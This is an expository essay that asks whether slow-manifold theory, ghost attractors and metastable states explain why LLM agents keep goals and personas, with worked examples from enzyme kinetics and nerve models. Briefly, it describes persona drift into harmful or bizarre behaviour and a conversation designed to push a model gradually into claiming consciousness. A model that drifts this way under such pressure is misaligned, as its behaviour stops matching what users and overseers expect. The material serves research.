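# Can slow-manifold theory explain persistent goals and personas in recurrent AI agents?

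## Slow manifolds, ghost attractors and metastable states

Slow-manifold theory describes systems in which some quantities change much faster than others. Together with ghost attractors and metastable states, it explains how a system can remain in one condition for a long time, but not for ever. The question here is whether it also explains how AI agents keep a goal or a persona. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, and it is recurrent because what it wrote or stored earlier becomes input to the next step. A goal is the objective that the agent's choices serve, and an observer measures it by what the agent does when objectives conflict. A persona is the character that a model presents. Raters can score it from behaviour, and researchers can also measure it from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. *The Assistant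 Axis*, a study of several language models, found a direction in these activations that tracks how far a model is operating as its default helpful Assistant. Deviations along this direction predict "persona drift", a slide into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is out of character. When a goal or persona is measured at every step, the shape of its curve over time is evidence about why the goal or persona persists.

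The state of a system is everything about it now that, together with later input, determines what it does next, or at least the probabilities of what it does next. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states return to and that the system does not leave by itself, like a marble's resting place at the bottom of a bowl. An agent in an attractor would never drift without an outside push, so attractors alone cannot explain goals and personas that persist but also drift on their own. The three ideas below describe conditions that last and then end, or that shift slowly while they last.

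### Fast and slow variables

Write y for the slow variables of a system and z for the fast ones. A fast–slow system then has the form

dy/dt = ε g(y, z, ε)

dz/dt = h(y, z, ε)

where ε is a small positive number and g and h are functions of ordinary size. With ε = 0.01, y needs about a hundred time units to cover the distance that z can cover in one.

When ε is zero, the slow variables y stay fixed, and z changes until it comes to rest at a point where h(y, z, 0) = 0. Each fixed value of y has one resting value of z, or sometimes several. These resting points form the critical manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or their counterpart in more dimensions.

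How useful the critical manifold is for the real system, in which ε is not zero, depends on how quickly the fast variables return to it after a disturbance. Eigenvalues measure this. Near a resting point, a small disturbance in a given direction grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. If λ is −2, the disturbance shrinks with a time constant of one half, meaning that it falls to about 37% of its size in half a unit of time. The critical manifold is normally hyperbolic if the eigenvalues for the fast directions (or their real parts, if they are complex) stay at least a fixed distance from zero everywhere on it. If they are also all negative, the manifold attracts nearby states.

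In the 1970s, Neil Fenichel worked out what happens to the critical manifold when ε is small but not zero. *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (Kuehn and Murphy, 2026) gives a compact modern statement of his result. For every sufficiently small ε, there is a slow manifold within a distance of order ε of the critical manifold, with the same shape up to smooth bending. It is locally invariant, meaning a trajectory on it can leave only through its edge. Substituting the resting value of z into the equation for y approximates the motion along it. Where the manifold is attracting, trajectories that start nearby converge exponentially fast to trajectories on it. After a short transient, the system therefore retains no trace of where z began, and any information about its past is in y.

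Two equations that can be solved exactly illustrate this: dy/dt = −εy and dz/dt = y − z. The critical manifold is the line z = y, and the eigenvalue across it is −1. The slow manifold is the line z = y/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01, it lies about 1% above the critical manifold because z lags behind y as y falls. If the system starts at y = 1 and z = 5, the gap between z and the slow manifold shrinks from about 4 to less than 0.004 after seven time units, while y loses only 7% of its value. y stays near 1 long after z has approached the slow manifold because y decays with a time constant of 100, while the gap closes with a time constant of 1. The condition "y is near 1" is still not an attractor, since y eventually decays to zero.

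*Slow Invariant Manifolds of Slow-Fast Dynamical Systems* (2020) sets out the theorem's hypotheses in full. The functions g and h must be smooth, the piece of critical manifold must be compact (bounded, with its edge included), and the fast eigenvalues must stay away from zero. The theorem allows some of them to be positive, but a manifold must attract from all sides if it is to store anything in a disturbed system. The theorem also requires a "sufficiently small ε" without giving a number. For a system whose equations nobody has written down, the practical substitute is to look for a time-scale gap, a clear separation between the slow rates of change and all the others. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) justify this substitute for approximate continuous attractors in trained networks in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*. They restate normal hyperbolicity as the requirement that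 the flow towards the manifold be uniformly faster than the flow along it. If a memory has to last some tens of seconds, they argue, a drift that takes 1,000 seconds or more has no practical effect on behaviour. Without a gap, a system with many different rates has no distinct slow part, and calling one of its conditions a slow manifold means only that it is slow.

The equations above describe continuous motion, while agents move in steps, one word or action at a time. Normal hyperbolicity can also be defined for steps. Each step multiplies a disturbance across the manifold by some factor, and the size of that factor must stay away from 1. According to *Discrete Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory* (2022), the theory of invariant manifolds for this case is in principle well established, although other parts of the fast–slow toolkit were still missing. Randomness and changing input are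 harder to accommodate, because Fenichel's theorem assumes a fixed law of motion without chance, whereas an agent samples its words at random and its input changes as it reads new messages.

In chemistry and physiology, the conditions often hold well enough for the theory to be useful, as in the Michaelis–Menten law for enzyme reactions. The theorem doesn't apply at points where the attraction towards the critical manifold falls to zero, and a second kind of slowness can appear there.

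### Ghost attractors

Consider a single variable x that obeys

dx/dt = μ + x²

with μ a fixed number. For negative μ there are two resting points, at x = −√(−μ) and x = +√(−μ). The eigenvalue at any x is the derivative of the right-hand side, 2x, so the left point attracts and the right one repels. As μ rises towards zero the two points approach each other, and at μ = 0 they merge. This event is a saddle-node bifurcation, a bifurcation being a change in the number or kind of resting points as a parameter varies. For positive μ no resting point is left. Every trajectory travels to the right for ever, but around x = 0 its speed is only about μ, and there it lingers. The slow region is the ghost of the attractor that has just disappeared.

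How long the delay lasts follows from a short calculation. The time needed to cover a small distance dx is that distance divided by the speed, dx/(μ + x²). Adding up these times from far left to far right means integrating, and the integral of 1/(μ + x²) is (1/√μ) arctan(x/√μ). The arctangent rises by π between the two ends, so the whole passage takes

T = π/√μ

At μ = 0.01 this gives about 31 time units, and at μ = 0.0001 about 314. *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (Kuehn, 2008) gives a formula for the time spent between x = −1 and x = 1 alone, which comes to 29.4 and 312 time units for the same values of μ. The system therefore spends nearly all its time near the ghost, and half the total time in the narrow strip between −√μ and +√μ.

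Kuehn shows that the inverse-square-root scaling holds for any generic saddle-node in a smooth system, whatever the number of variables, because the motion close to the bifurcation reduces to a single direction. But if the quadratic term vanishes and x⁴ takes its place, the delay grows as μ^(−3/4). If the non-smooth term √|x| replaces x², the passage time stays bounded as μ goes to zero, so there is no long delay. An experimenter who can tune μ can therefore test for an ordinary ghost by reducing μ a hundredfold, which should lengthen the stay tenfold.

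There is no generally accepted definition of a ghost, as Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, point out before proposing their own. Theirs has three conditions, which apply to a point within a closed and bounded region of states:

- Slowness: the speed of the system has its minimum for the region at that point, and the minimum is not zero.
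- Non-invariance: no trajectory stays in the region for ever.
- Parental saddle-node: as the parameters move back to a bifurcation value, the slow point converges on a saddle-node, and no other kind of saddle-node lies closer in the space of parameters.

Most long transients probably meet the first two conditions, as Koch and Nandan concede, so identifying a ghost depends mainly on the third. The third is also the hardest to check, because it would require searching all of a system's parameters for a bifurcation. Their program, GhostID, instead looks for a trace that the bifurcation leaves behind, a change of sign in a local eigenvalue. In the equation above, this eigenvalue is 2x, which is negative before the middle of the ghost and positive after it, so neighbouring trajectories first crowd together and then spread apart. Koch and Nandan conjecture, but have not proved, that every saddle-node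 ghost has this change of sign, and they allow that other mechanisms might produce it too. In their trials, GhostID found the ghost in a model of coral reefs overgrown by algae. It correctly identified no ghost in the slow passages near unstable resting points in a predator–prey model or in the fast–slow oscillations of a model nerve cell. All of these models have known equations, from which the eigenvalues can be computed, but a curve of measured behaviour does not provide those eigenvalues.

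Other writers use "ghost" more loosely. *A ghost mechanism* (2025), a study of abrupt learning in recurrent networks, defines a ghost as a slow point where the directions across the flow are stable, without requiring a parent bifurcation. Ságodi and colleagues use "ghost" continuous attractor to mean a slow manifold. By Koch and Nandan's standard that is a misnomer, because a slow manifold is invariant and a trajectory drifting along it may settle there permanently, whereas a trajectory always leaves a ghost.

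### Metastable states

Metastability is the broadest of the three ideas. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many meanings neuroscientists give the term and extracts a common definition of a metastable regime as long-lived but transient. The paper associates each such regime with an almost-invariant region, a set of states that a trajectory, once inside, has a high probability of still occupying some time later. The probability required depends on the application, and the paper acknowledges that no objective threshold exists. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so ghosts and several kinds of chaotic motion all qualify. Calling a persona metastable in this sense therefore describes how long it lasts but doesn't explain why.

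Random kicks cause metastability in the simplest example, a ball in one of two wells separated by a hill. Each well would be an attractor if there were no kicks. The kicked ball moves around in one well for a long time, until a chance run of kicks in the right direction carries it over the hill.

The standard tool for systems that move in random steps is the Markov chain, a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next move depends only on the present state. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* loosely describes a metastable chain as one whose states fall into groups, where passing from one group to another typically takes much longer than settling down within a group. The paper calls a precise definition "a rather tricky business" and builds one from probabilities of reaching one place before returning to another, which are easier to compute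 than times. Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues use such a definition in *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains* to prove two results about a large class of chains. First, if P is the matrix of transition probabilities, each metastable state has its own eigenvalue of 1 − P, almost equal to one divided by the mean time to exit from that state. Second, the exit times follow an exponential distribution very closely.

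Two states are enough to see most of this. Suppose that an agent is either in condition A or in condition B, with these probabilities at each step:

| | next step in A | next step in B |
|---|---|---|
| now in A | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| now in B | 0.005 | 0.995 |

A stay in A lasts 1/0.02 = 50 steps on average, and a stay in B lasts 1/0.005 = 200. In the long run the agent spends a fifth of its time in A. If p is the probability of being in A now, the probability one step later is 0.98p + 0.005(1 − p), so the distance of p from 0.2 is multiplied by 0.975 at every step. This factor, 1 − 0.02 − 0.005, is the second eigenvalue of the table (the first is always 1). Its time constant is the length of a step divided by minus the natural logarithm of the eigenvalue, which gives −1/ln 0.975, or about 39.5 steps. *Log-periodic oscillations as real-time signatures of hierarchical dynamics in proteins* (2023)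 applies the same formula to molecules that jump between shapes.

That figure is shorter than either mean stay because it measures how quickly the starting condition becomes irrelevant to a forecast, and exits from both states contribute to that. If B were almost permanent, with an exit probability of, say, 0.0001, the eigenvalue would be 0.9799. Its distance from 1 would then be 0.0201, close to A's exit probability of 0.02, in line with the theorem of Bovier and colleagues.

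The example also shows how an average over runs can mislead anyone who measures agents. If a thousand runs start in A, the share in A at each step, including runs that left and came back, falls smoothly from 100% to about 49% at step 40 and 26% at step 100. Each run stays in A unchanged until it jumps, even though the curve looks like gradual drift. A stay's chance of ending doesn't change with its length. It is 2% at the first step and still 2% at the next step for the roughly 13% of stays that outlast 100 steps.

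A two-state chain leaves out one part of the definition, the quick settling within each group. Suppose each condition has two variants, such as terse and talkative, and the agent switches between them with probability 0.25 at every step, independently of everything else. The four-state chain has eigenvalues 1, 0.975, 0.5 and about 0.49. The component with eigenvalue 1 does not decay. The others have time constants of 39.5 steps for the condition and 1.4 steps for both components involving the variants. This time-scale gap justifies lumping the four states into two.

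### Four causes of delay in one equation

The equation for the ghost can also produce slow drift, a delay near a saddle and noise-driven hopping, depending on μ, the starting point and the amount of noise. The curves for these three behaviors and the ghost can look alike, but the behaviors respond quite differently to a change in conditions.

To produce slow drift, let μ itself rise from −1 at 0.001 per time unit, and start x at its attracting resting point, also −1. Here x is the fast variable and μ the slow one. The critical manifold is the curve of resting points, and x follows its attracting half. x takes about 750 time units to move from −1 to −0.5, while a push away from the curve dies out with a time constant between 0.5 and 1. As μ nears zero, the attraction fades and normal hyperbolicity fails, and soon afterwards x runs away to the right. Slow drift can therefore end in an abrupt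 exit, but it is identified by the gradual movement before the exit.

The ghost exists only when μ is fixed slightly above zero. At μ = 0.01, every trajectory takes the 31 time units derived earlier to pass through and leaves on the same side.

With μ fixed at −0.01, the rest at x = 0.1 is repelling. If the system has a second variable that decays to zero, this point is a saddle, which attracts in one direction and repels in the other. A trajectory that starts 0.001 to its right takes about 26 time units to run away, and one that starts a thousand times closer takes 61. A trajectory that starts to its left falls back to the attractor at −0.1. A long stay at the saddle therefore requires x to start very close to 0.1, and noise pushes it away from that value. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* finds that the typical time to leave grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ, where σ is the strength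 of the noise, so more noise means an earlier departure.

Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024) compared the saddle and the ghost in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* by simulating this two-variable system under random noise. At the saddle, the time spent in the slow region fell steadily as the noise grew. At the ghost, it stayed constant over two orders of magnitude of noise and halved only when the noise strength reached about 0.1. They conclude that theories built on saddles cannot account for the reliable long transients of noisy natural systems. In their survey, however, Rossi and colleagues describe a cycle that leads from one saddle to the next as robust against noise once a stimulus has set it up. In the simulations by Koch and colleagues, the time needed to go round such a cycle shrank quickly as noise increased.

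The fourth case, hopping, keeps μ at −0.01 but starts at the attractor. Without noise x would stay there for ever. Hathcock and Sethna (2019), in *Reaction rates and the noisy saddle-node bifurcation*, analyse exactly this equation with random kicks of amplitude g, and when the barrier is high compared with the noise the mean time to escape is

T = (π/√|μ|) · exp(8|μ|^(3/2) / (3g²))

The first factor is the formula for the ghost and equals 31 here. The second comes from having to climb the barrier, and it is extremely sensitive to noise. Halving g from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the mean stay from about 25,000 time units to about 10¹³. At μ = +0.01, the same halving leaves the ghost's mean passage time at about 31.

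Metastable states and ghosts differ as much in the spread of their stay times as in the mean. Escape times over a high barrier are exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation equals their mean and very short stays are common. For the ghost at μ = 0.01 and g = 0.02, the mean is 31 and a weak-noise estimate of the standard deviation is roughly 7. Hathcock and Sethna show that the distribution of stay times at a ghost approaches a bell curve as the noise becomes small compared with the slope.

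There is no sharp border between the two regimes. Their exact formula covers the whole range, and with g = 0.02 the mean stay rises from 31 at μ = 0.01 to about 85 at μ = 0 and 25,000 at μ = −0.01. A noisy system very close to the bifurcation is neither clearly a ghost nor clearly a shallow well, and its stay lengths will have an intermediate distribution. We can therefore infer the mechanism from a histogram of stay lengths only if the system is some distance from the bifurcation.

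### Three readings of the hypothesis

An agent's goal or persona might be a slow manifold, a ghost attractor or a metastable state. All three possibilities are worth testing, but the evidence so far is thin. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) sorts about 200 papers into a table of correspondences, each marked as proved, measured or conjectured. For text generation, the entry under metastability and slow manifolds is "long coherent stretches before drift", marked as a conjecture. The entry under saddles and ghosts is a question mark, because Farid found no study that tests the idea. A saddle is a weaker candidate than the other three, because a model that samples its words at random would have to be placed on it very precisely to stay there for long.

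On the first reading, personas or goals form a continuum, and the agent slides along it. Everything else about its state (the topic of the moment, the turn of phrase) settles quickly around wherever it happens to be. On the second, the assigned condition was an attractor under slightly different circumstances, for instance with a firmer instruction, and what remains holds the agent for a while before it leaves. The third makes each condition a well, with chance events in sampling or in the conversation as the kicks. The predicted signatures are these:

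| | Slow manifold | Ghost | Metastable under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of a single run | graded drift through intermediate values | a plateau, then a one-way exit | random switching, possibly back and forth |
| Lengths of stay over many runs | set by the starting point and the speed of drift | bunched around a typical value | roughly exponential |
| Effect of less noise | less scatter about the same drift | mean stay hardly changes | stays become much longer |
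| Effect of a small push | lasts if it points along the manifold, fades otherwise | brings the exit forward or delays it | fades unless it crosses the barrier |

Philosophers and AI researchers debate a version of this choice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks what, if anything, in a language model could count as one individual, and considers whether the space of personas is a smooth continuum or contains distinct regions. It proposes two marks of a basin of attraction. A region is privileged if the model tends to converge on it, and sticky if the model resists leaving. These marks would be evidence against a featureless continuum, but they do not distinguish a well from a ghost, which also draws in nearby trajectories and holds them for a time. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the lengths of many stays or varying the noise.

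Other mechanisms can produce the same signatures. Rossi and colleagues warn that a fully deterministic chaotic system can also switch between regions after exponentially distributed times, so exponential stays do not prove that noise causes the switching. Non-exponential stays do not rule out hopping either, since the barrier may change during the stay. Farid measured such a case in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. When these models fall into a loop and repeat a phrase, each repetition enters the text they read next, and the barrier to leaving the loop grows until it levels off. The chance of escape therefore falls with time spent in the loop, whereas it would stay constant in a simple well and rise near a ghost attractor. A goal could likewise become harder for an agent to leave as its context fills up with its own past behaviour.

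Slowly changing outside pressure can also be mistaken for a slow manifold. *Where is the Mind?* discusses a conversation designed to push a model gradually into claiming to be conscious. Over the conversation, the model's position moved steadily away from the Assistant end of the axis, while its activations fluctuated from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. This pattern could be drift along a slow manifold, or the model could have no slow variable and be responding afresh to each message as the messages slowly change. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to stop the pushing and see whether the model stays where it is.

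## Enzyme reactions and nerve impulses

Koch and Nandan note that a gap between time scales was the first explanation of long transients and is still the one mathematicians understand best. Two of its clearest successes are in enzyme chemistry and nerve physiology. Researchers in both fields started with equations of motion, so they could calculate which variables were slow and how large the gap was.

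### From mass action to the Michaelis–Menten law

An enzyme E binds a molecule of substrate S, the substance that it converts, and forms a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and frees the enzyme:

E + S ⇌ C → E + P

Binding has the rate constant k₁, unbinding k₋₁ and the release of product k₂. Under the law of mass action, the rate of each step is its constant times the concentrations of the substances that enter it. The reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so if e₀ is the total amount and c is the concentration of complex, the free enzyme is e₀ − c. With s for the free substrate, the equations are

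ds/dt = −k₁(e₀ − c)s + k₋₁c

dc/dt = k₁(e₀ − c)s − (k₋₁ + k₂)c

Product appears at the rate v = k₂c. At the start s = s₀ and c = 0.

The quasi-steady-state assumption is that, after a brief initial transient, the complex is always in balance with whatever substrate is left. Setting dc/dt to zero gives c = e₀s/(Km + s), and therefore

v = Vmax·s/(Km + s)

where Km = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁ is the Michaelis constant and Vmax = k₂e₀ is the highest possible rate. This is the Michaelis–Menten law. The steady state is only "quasi" because c does change, falling as the substrate runs out.

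To find out when the assumption holds, Segel and Slemrod (1989), in *The Quasi-Steady-State Assumption*, estimated two times. While the substrate is still close to s₀, the complex approaches its balanced value with a time constant of 1/(k₁(s₀ + Km)). After that, the substrate needs a time of about (s₀ + Km)/(k₂e₀) to change substantially. The law requires the first time to be much shorter than the second. It also takes s₀ as the starting value for the slow phase, so the substrate must hardly fall during the transient. Its fastest possible loss, k₁e₀s₀, kept up for the whole transient, would remove the fraction

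ε = e₀/(s₀ + Km)

Segel and Slemrod's condition is that this number be small. Whenever it is, the two times are well separated too.

The same number appears when the equations are put into the fast–slow form of the previous section. Let y be the substrate as a fraction of s₀, let z be the complex as a fraction of e₀s₀/(s₀ + Km), and count time τ in units of the fast time constant. Then

dy/dτ = ε(−y + ayz + bz)

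dz/dτ = y − ayz − (1 − a)z

with a = s₀/(s₀ + Km) and b = (k₋₁/k₁)/(s₀ + Km), both between 0 and 1. The critical manifold is z = y/(1 − a + ay), which is the Michaelis–Menten balance in the new units. The eigenvalue across it is −(1 − a + ay). It moves from −1 at the start to −(1 − a) when the substrate has gone, and never reaches zero. Fenichel's theorem therefore covers the whole course of the reaction.

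With e₀ = 1, s₀ = 100 and Km = 50, ε is 1/150, or about 0.007. If k₁ = 1, k₋₁ = 40 and k₂ = 10, the complex settles with a time constant of 0.0067, while the substrate changes over about 15 time units. Under the Michaelis–Menten law, the initial rate is 6.7 and half the substrate is gone after 8.5 time units, more than a thousand times the fast time constant.

Earlier analyses, including a classic one by Heineken, Tsuchiya and Aris, had used e₀/s₀ as the small parameter, but that ratio can wrongly rule out the law. If e₀ and s₀ are both 1 and Km is 50, the ratio is 1, yet ε is only 0.02 and the law works. Segel and Slemrod remark that applied mathematicians and chemists had studied the problem for at least 25 years before anyone found broad enough conditions. *Rigorous estimates for the quasi-steady state approximation of the Michaelis-Menten reaction mechanism* (2023) has since proved error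 bounds of order ε.

According to *On the quasi-steady-state approximation in an open Michaelis–Menten reaction mechanism* (2021), the almost universally accepted condition is now the stricter one that e₀ be much smaller than Km, whatever the initial amount of substrate. This makes sense for a reaction that runs to completion, because as s falls, the relevant ratio, e₀/(s + Km), rises towards e₀/Km, which is 0.02 in the example.

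*Accuracy versus Predominance* (Srivastava, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wide time-scale gap does not by itself make the Michaelis–Menten law accurate. In its counterexample, e₀ equals Km and k₂ is much smaller than k₋₁, so binding and unbinding are far faster than conversion and the gap is wide. But towards the end of the reaction, half of the remaining substrate is bound to the enzyme, and its release replenishes the free substrate. The law leaves out this reserve, so it predicts that the last of the substrate will decay with rate constant k₂, when the true rate constant is k₂/2. The system has a slow manifold, but free substrate alone is the wrong variable for describing motion along it.

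Srivastava and colleagues also distinguish whether a reduction is accurate from whether it is the best one available. If product release is slow, a different slow-manifold reduction fits the same reaction, and the two can be almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Michaelis–Menten law is reliably the better of the two only when e₀ is small compared with k₂/k₁. In the worked example that ratio is 0.1, so the example passes this test by a smaller margin than it passes the others.

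### When enzyme is abundant

Living cells and industrial processes sometimes contain more enzyme than substrate. Borghans, De Boer and Segel (1996), in *Extending the Quasi-Steady State Approximation by Changing Variables*, studied this situation with k₁ = 10, k₋₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.1 and s₀ = 0.1, which makes Km = 0.11. At e₀ = 0.01 the ratio ε is about 0.05, and their simulated reaction followed the standard reduction closely. At e₀ = 1 the ratio is 4.8, and most of the free substrate bound to the enzyme before the slow phase began.

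In this second case, the Michaelis–Menten balance gives an impossible initial value of 0.48 for the amount of complex, almost five times as much as all the substrate in the system could form.

Borghans and colleagues repaired the reduction by changing the slow variable. Binding moves substrate from free to bound but leaves the total, s_T = s + c, unchanged. Only the release of product reduces the total:

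ds_T/dt = −k₂c

Setting dc/dt to zero as before, but with s replaced by s_T − c, gives a quadratic equation for the complex:

c² − (e₀ + Km + s_T)c + e₀s_T = 0

Only the smaller root is physical, because the larger would exceed the amount of enzyme. The table compares the initial rates from the two reductions, calculated for their parameters.

| Enzyme e₀ | e₀/(s₀ + Km) | Rate, Michaelis–Menten | Rate, total substrate |
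|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00048 | 0.00046 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.048 | 0.0089 |
| 100 | 476 | 4.8 | 0.0100 |

The rate cannot exceed k₂s₀ = 0.01, which it would reach if every substrate molecule were bound to an enzyme. The total-substrate reduction stays within this limit. At e₀ = 1, it predicts that half the substrate becomes product in about 7.7 time units, whereas the standard law predicts 1.3.

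The repaired reduction is usually called the total quasi-steady-state approximation. For it to be valid, Borghans and colleagues require k₂e₀/(k₁(e₀ + s₀ + Km)²) to be much less than 1. For e₀ = 1 in the table, this expression equals 0.007, about as small as ε was in the first example. The expression can never exceed 1/4, because k₂/k₁ is at most Km, and e₀Km/(e₀ + Km)² reaches its maximum of 1/4 when e₀ and Km are equal. *Dynamical aspects of the total QSSA in Enzyme Kinetics* (2017) gives this bound as the main reason the total reduction works so much better than the standard one.

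The condition also indicates where the total reduction should be least accurate. When Borghans and colleagues raised k₂ to 10, Km became 1.1. At e₀ = 1 the number rose to 0.21, and the simulated reaction did not settle onto the predicted curve. At e₀ = 100 the number falls to 0.01, and the simulation agreed with the reduction again. It follows directly from the formula that the approximation gets worse and then better as enzyme is added, though this would be hard to guess from the chemistry.

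### Finding the slow variables by computer

A person can guess the slow variable in an enzyme reaction with one substrate, but combustion is too complex for that. Its chemical time scales run from about a billionth of a second to a hundred seconds, and chemists traditionally simplified it by deciding, reaction by reaction, which steps to treat as balanced. Maas and Pope (1992), in *Simplifying Chemical Kinetics*, replaced these decisions with a calculation. At each chemical composition, they computed the eigenvalues of the rate equations and the corresponding directions. They then searched for the compositions at which all motion along the fastest directions had stopped. They called the set of these compositions an intrinsic low-dimensional manifold. Their method requires only the rate equations and the number of dimensions to keep.

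Maas and Pope tested their method on a mixture of carbon monoxide, hydrogen and air, with 13 chemical species and 67 reactions. Because the total amount of each of the four elements is fixed, the mixture can change in only nine dimensions. They reduced these to two, the amounts of carbon dioxide and water, and looked up the amounts of the other species in a table. Simulated reactions from very different starting mixtures reached the two-dimensional surface within 0.1 milliseconds.

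At high temperatures, carbon dioxide alone was enough to describe the reactions. At low temperatures, the reactions approached the one-dimensional curve but merged with it only as the mixture heated up, and adding a second variable improved the description considerably. The number of slow variables in a system can therefore depend on its conditions. The method works without chemical intuition but requires the full equations to calculate the eigenvalues.

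### Four variables of a nerve cell become two

A nerve impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across a cell's membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described it in the giant axon (the long output fibre) of the squid with four variables: the voltage V and three gating variables, m, h and n, each between 0 and 1. The voltage obeys

C_M dV/dt = −g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L) + I

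where C_M is the membrane's capacitance, I is an applied current, and the other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g is a maximal conductance and each E the voltage at which that current reverses. A rise in m opens the sodium channels, a fall in h shuts them again, and a rise in n opens the potassium channels. Each gate moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, with its own time constant: dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m)/τ_m(V), and likewise for h and n.

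In *Asymptotic properties of mathematical models of excitability*, Biktasheva, Simitev and colleagues calculated how quickly each variable responds during an impulse. V and m swap order as the fastest variable, and h and n also swap order, but V and m both stay faster than h and n throughout. This leaves two slow variables, one more than in the popular simplified model.

The textbook chapter *Dimensionality Reduction and Phase Plane Analysis*, from *Neuronal Dynamics*, reaches the simplified model in two steps. It replaces m with its resting value m∞(V), the same kind of quasi-steady-state assumption used for the enzyme complex. It then merges h and n into a single recovery variable w, because n and 1 − h follow similar courses. Richard FitzHugh had already used this similarity in 1961, reporting in *Impulses and Physiological States in Theoretical Models of Nerve Membrane* that h and n stay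 within 0.1 of the line h + n = 0.85 during an impulse. The first step relies on a time-scale gap, but the second relies on an observed similarity between two curves, which slow-manifold theory does not explain.

FitzHugh did not try to reproduce the exact shape of the impulse. He chose the simplest equations with the right qualitative behaviour, and Jin-ichi Nagumo and colleagues later built an electrical circuit that obeyed them. In the notation and with the values of Brown University's *The FitzHugh-Nagumo Model*, they are

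dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I

dw/dt = 0.08(v + 0.7 − 0.8w)

Here v stands for the voltage, and the factor 0.08 plays the part of ε.

### Once round the cycle

The critical manifold is the curve w = v − v³/3 + I, and the eigenvalue across it is 1 − v². The eigenvalue is negative on the left branch (v below −1) and the right branch (v above 1), so both attract. It is positive on the middle branch, which repels. The middle branch meets the left branch at a fold at v = −1 and the right branch at a fold at v = 1, where the eigenvalue is zero.

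Without an applied current, the system rests on the left branch at v = −1.2 and w = −0.625. Suppose a brief shock increases v before w has time to change. At this value of w, the middle branch lies at v = −0.79. If the shock leaves v below that value, v returns to rest. If the shock pushes v well above it, v rises rapidly to the right branch, near v = 2, producing the upstroke of the impulse.

On the right branch, w rises slowly and the state moves up the curve until it reaches the fold at v = 1 and w = 0.67. There the attracting and repelling branches meet and end in a saddle-node bifurcation, the same kind of bifurcation that produced the ghost in the previous section, with w as the changing parameter. The state then jumps back to the left branch at v = −2, where w falls slowly and the cell returns to rest.

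The middle branch of this circuit explains both the threshold and the refractory period of nerves. At rest, a shock has to move v by about 0.41 to set off an impulse, or slightly more because w starts to rise while v is still crossing. Just after the jump back, the middle branch is about 3 units away, and for still higher w there is no middle branch to cross. By the time w has fallen to zero, the distance is 1.73, still four times what it is at rest. Physiologists had long distinguished an absolute refractory period, in which no shock works, from a relative one, in which only a stronger shock does. FitzHugh marked both as regions of the (v, w) plane.

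A steady current I can make the cell fire repeatedly. It raises the whole cubic curve by I, which moves the resting point along the curve. For I between about 0.33 and 1.42, the resting point lies on the middle branch and is unstable. The state then moves down the left branch to the fold at v = −1, jumps right, climbs to the other fold, jumps left and repeats the cycle. Above about 1.42, the resting point lies on the right branch and is stable, so a very strong current stops the cell from firing.

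FitzHugh uses the same picture to explain why a nerve can fire when an experimenter switches off an inhibiting current. The current lowers the resting value of w. When it stops, the curve returns at once to its old position, but w changes slowly and stays low for a while. The state is then on the far side of the threshold, and an impulse follows. Because w still reflects the earlier current, the cell behaves differently from one that has been at rest all along, even though both now receive the same input.

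### Where the nerve model misleads

FitzHugh's analysis shows that an impulse can be of intermediate size, whereas the account of slow branches and instant jumps allows only a full impulse or none. This happens when a shock places the state almost exactly on the boundary, so that the state travels up along the repelling middle branch before it leaves to one side. FitzHugh labelled this part of the plane "No Man's Land". His analog computer could not follow such a path forwards for long, because its noise always pushed the state to the left or right, so he traced the boundary by running time backwards.

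A canard is a trajectory that passes a fold and then stays close to a repelling branch for some time. *Canards Existence in FitzHugh-Nagumo and Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Models* (Ginoux and Llibre, 2018) proves that canards exist in the four-variable Hodgkin–Huxley model and in a pair of coupled FitzHugh–Nagumo cells. Fenichel's theorem does not apply at folds, so analyzing canards requires separate methods.

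In practice, canards hardly help a noisy system stay in place. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations with I = 0, a leading-order estimate shows a deviation from the middle branch growing by a factor of more than ten thousand while the state climbs from the threshold to v = 0. The state must therefore start extremely close to the branch to stay near it, and a saddle requires similar precision.

Making ε very small also distorts the impulse. Biktasheva and colleagues made the fast pair of Hodgkin–Huxley variables a thousand times faster, and the impulse changed from roughly triangular to rectangular, with the voltage falling at the end as abruptly as it rose at the beginning. The fast and slow variables in the real squid axon therefore differ enough in speed to explain why there are two phases, but not enough for the limit to predict their shape.

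Heart tissue is a more serious problem for models that sort variables into fixed fast and slow groups. In a detailed model of the human atrium, the front of an excitation wave can dissolve when it runs into tissue that is still recovering, and it does not re-form once the tissue can be excited again. Fronts in FitzHugh–Nagumo models, by contrast, can stop and restart. Biktasheva and colleagues trace the difference to the voltage, which in heart cells is fast during the upstroke and slow afterwards, so a model that always treats it as fast is wrong. They had to build a different reduction in which the same variable can be fast at one time and slow at another.

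### What made these explanations

The slow quantities in both cases are physical. A chemist can measure total substrate, and h and n describe the recovery of sodium and potassium channels. The size of the timescale gap also came from separate measurements. A biochemist who knows e₀, s₀ and Km can compute ε = 0.007 before mixing anything. When enzyme is abundant, the same formula gives 4.8, which is too large to assume a gap. Without such a number, saying "the complex settles quickly" would only redescribe the observed curve.

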